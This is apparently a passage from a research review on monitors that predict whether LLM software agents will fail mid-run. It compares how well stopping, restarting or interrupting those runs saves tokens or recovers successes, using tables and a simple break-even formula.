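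They compared it with a rule based only on the number of steps and with an adapted version of *AgentStop*. Pham, Katevas and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentStop* to save energy on consumer devices, and it uses signals such as token probabilities and repeated steps. The results below are for Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Target share of successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Tokens saved | Tokens saved, AgentStop | Tokens saved, step count |
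|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 28.0% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 49.0% | 37.2% | 33.7% |

At the 5% setting, the success rate would fall from 66.6% to about 63%, and tokens per solved task would fall by about 16%. At the 25% setting, the success rate would fall to about 51%. Without retraining, the same monitor saved 14.6% to 16.0% of tokens on three other models at the 5% setting.

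Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes on the agent's activations instead. The system checks a run after each of its first six rounds and can stop it at any check. They set the cutoffs together so that a chosen share of successful runs would pass every check. Across three small models and two environments, the system saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, and 14% to 45% with a target of 95%.

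Verifying a strict limit on lost successes takes a lot of data. If a system loses none of *n* successful test runs, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it keeps at least 0.05^(1/*n*) of all successes. Showing that it keeps at least 99% takes at least 299 successful runs.

A wrong prediction does less harm when the aim is to measure an agent rather than use its work. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed *EarlyEval* to make benchmarks cheaper by ending a run once its success or failure seems clear. It cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% and changed agents' measured success rates by only one or two percentage points on average. The method doesn't suit a user who needs the finished work, because it also stops runs that are likely to succeed.

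Stopping runs may also add little once the agent chooses its tasks well. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a monitor to a good method of choosing tasks, the number of tasks solved fell by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but every interval included zero. Their monitor predicted the outcome after five turns, when signs of a failing run are weak. Wang and colleagues' monitor waits longer, which may partly explain its better results.

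### Starting again

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a second attempt could recover the lost successes. In one version, the agent started from scratch. In the other, it received the stopped run's code changes but not its reasoning, and could inspect, use or ignore the changes.

At the 25% setting, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. The percentages in the paper imply that 80 of these would have succeeded and 114 would have failed.

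| Second attempt | Successes lost | Failures recovered | Final success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 22 | 23 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| With the earlier changes available | 7 | 33 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Starting from scratch gained one success in 500 runs. Making the earlier changes available helped largely because runs stopped by mistake had often already done useful work. With this version, success rates for two other models rose by 3 to 4 points. But the researchers don't compare it with other ways of using 44% more tokens, such as retrying some tasks and choosing the better result.

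The low recovery rate from scratch would be expected if the monitor mostly identifies hard tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) explains why with an example. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Then 90% of its failures are on hard tasks, where another attempt will probably fail too. A monitor that recognizes hard tasks catches these failures but misses the ones on easy tasks, which another attempt would usually fix.

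In their data from seven models on SWE-benchVerified, the monitors' scores added no measurable information beyond how hard each task was and which model had attempted it. Repeated runs by two older models showed that the same model often solves a task in one run and fails it in another. Retrying can therefore help, but these monitors could hardly identify the runs worth retrying.

Switching to another model has a similar problem. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the tasks, and 86.8% were solved by at least one model. But choosing a model for each task in advance gained only 0.4 points over the best model, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.9. Sending every failure to a fixed second model gained 6.9 points, but that requires knowing which attempts failed.

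### When interrupting an agent does harm

Acting on a monitor's predictions can lower an agent's success rate even when the monitor has a high AUROC. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its history. On HotpotQA, the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version of the system. The AUROC came from only 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect which tasks were hard.

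Let *f* be the agent's failure rate without interruptions, *r* the share of failures that interruptions turn into successes, and *d* the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate changes by

*fr* − (1 − *f*)*d*,

so interruptions help only when *f* is above *d* / (*r* + *d*). The table applies this formula to three of the experiments. The first three rows use rates calculated from the published results, and the last uses estimates that Vasudev and colleagues made from a 50-task pilot.

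| Intervention | Failure rate without it | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Helps above a failure rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection when in doubt, ALFWorld | 36% | 39% | 6% | 13% |
| Restart with earlier changes, Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Restart from scratch, Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 14% | 7% | 32% |
| Undoing actions or adding warnings, Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% |

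The two restart methods responded to the same alarms, so the difference in their results comes entirely from what happened after each alarm. Restarting from scratch barely helped because the agent's failure rate was only just above the level where restarts begin to help.

In the last row, the agent failed often enough for interruptions to help. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. But the pilot had only about five successes in each pass through the 50 tasks, so the estimate that interruptions ruin 56% of successes is very rough. Some of the runs counted as ruined might have failed on a second attempt even without an interruption.
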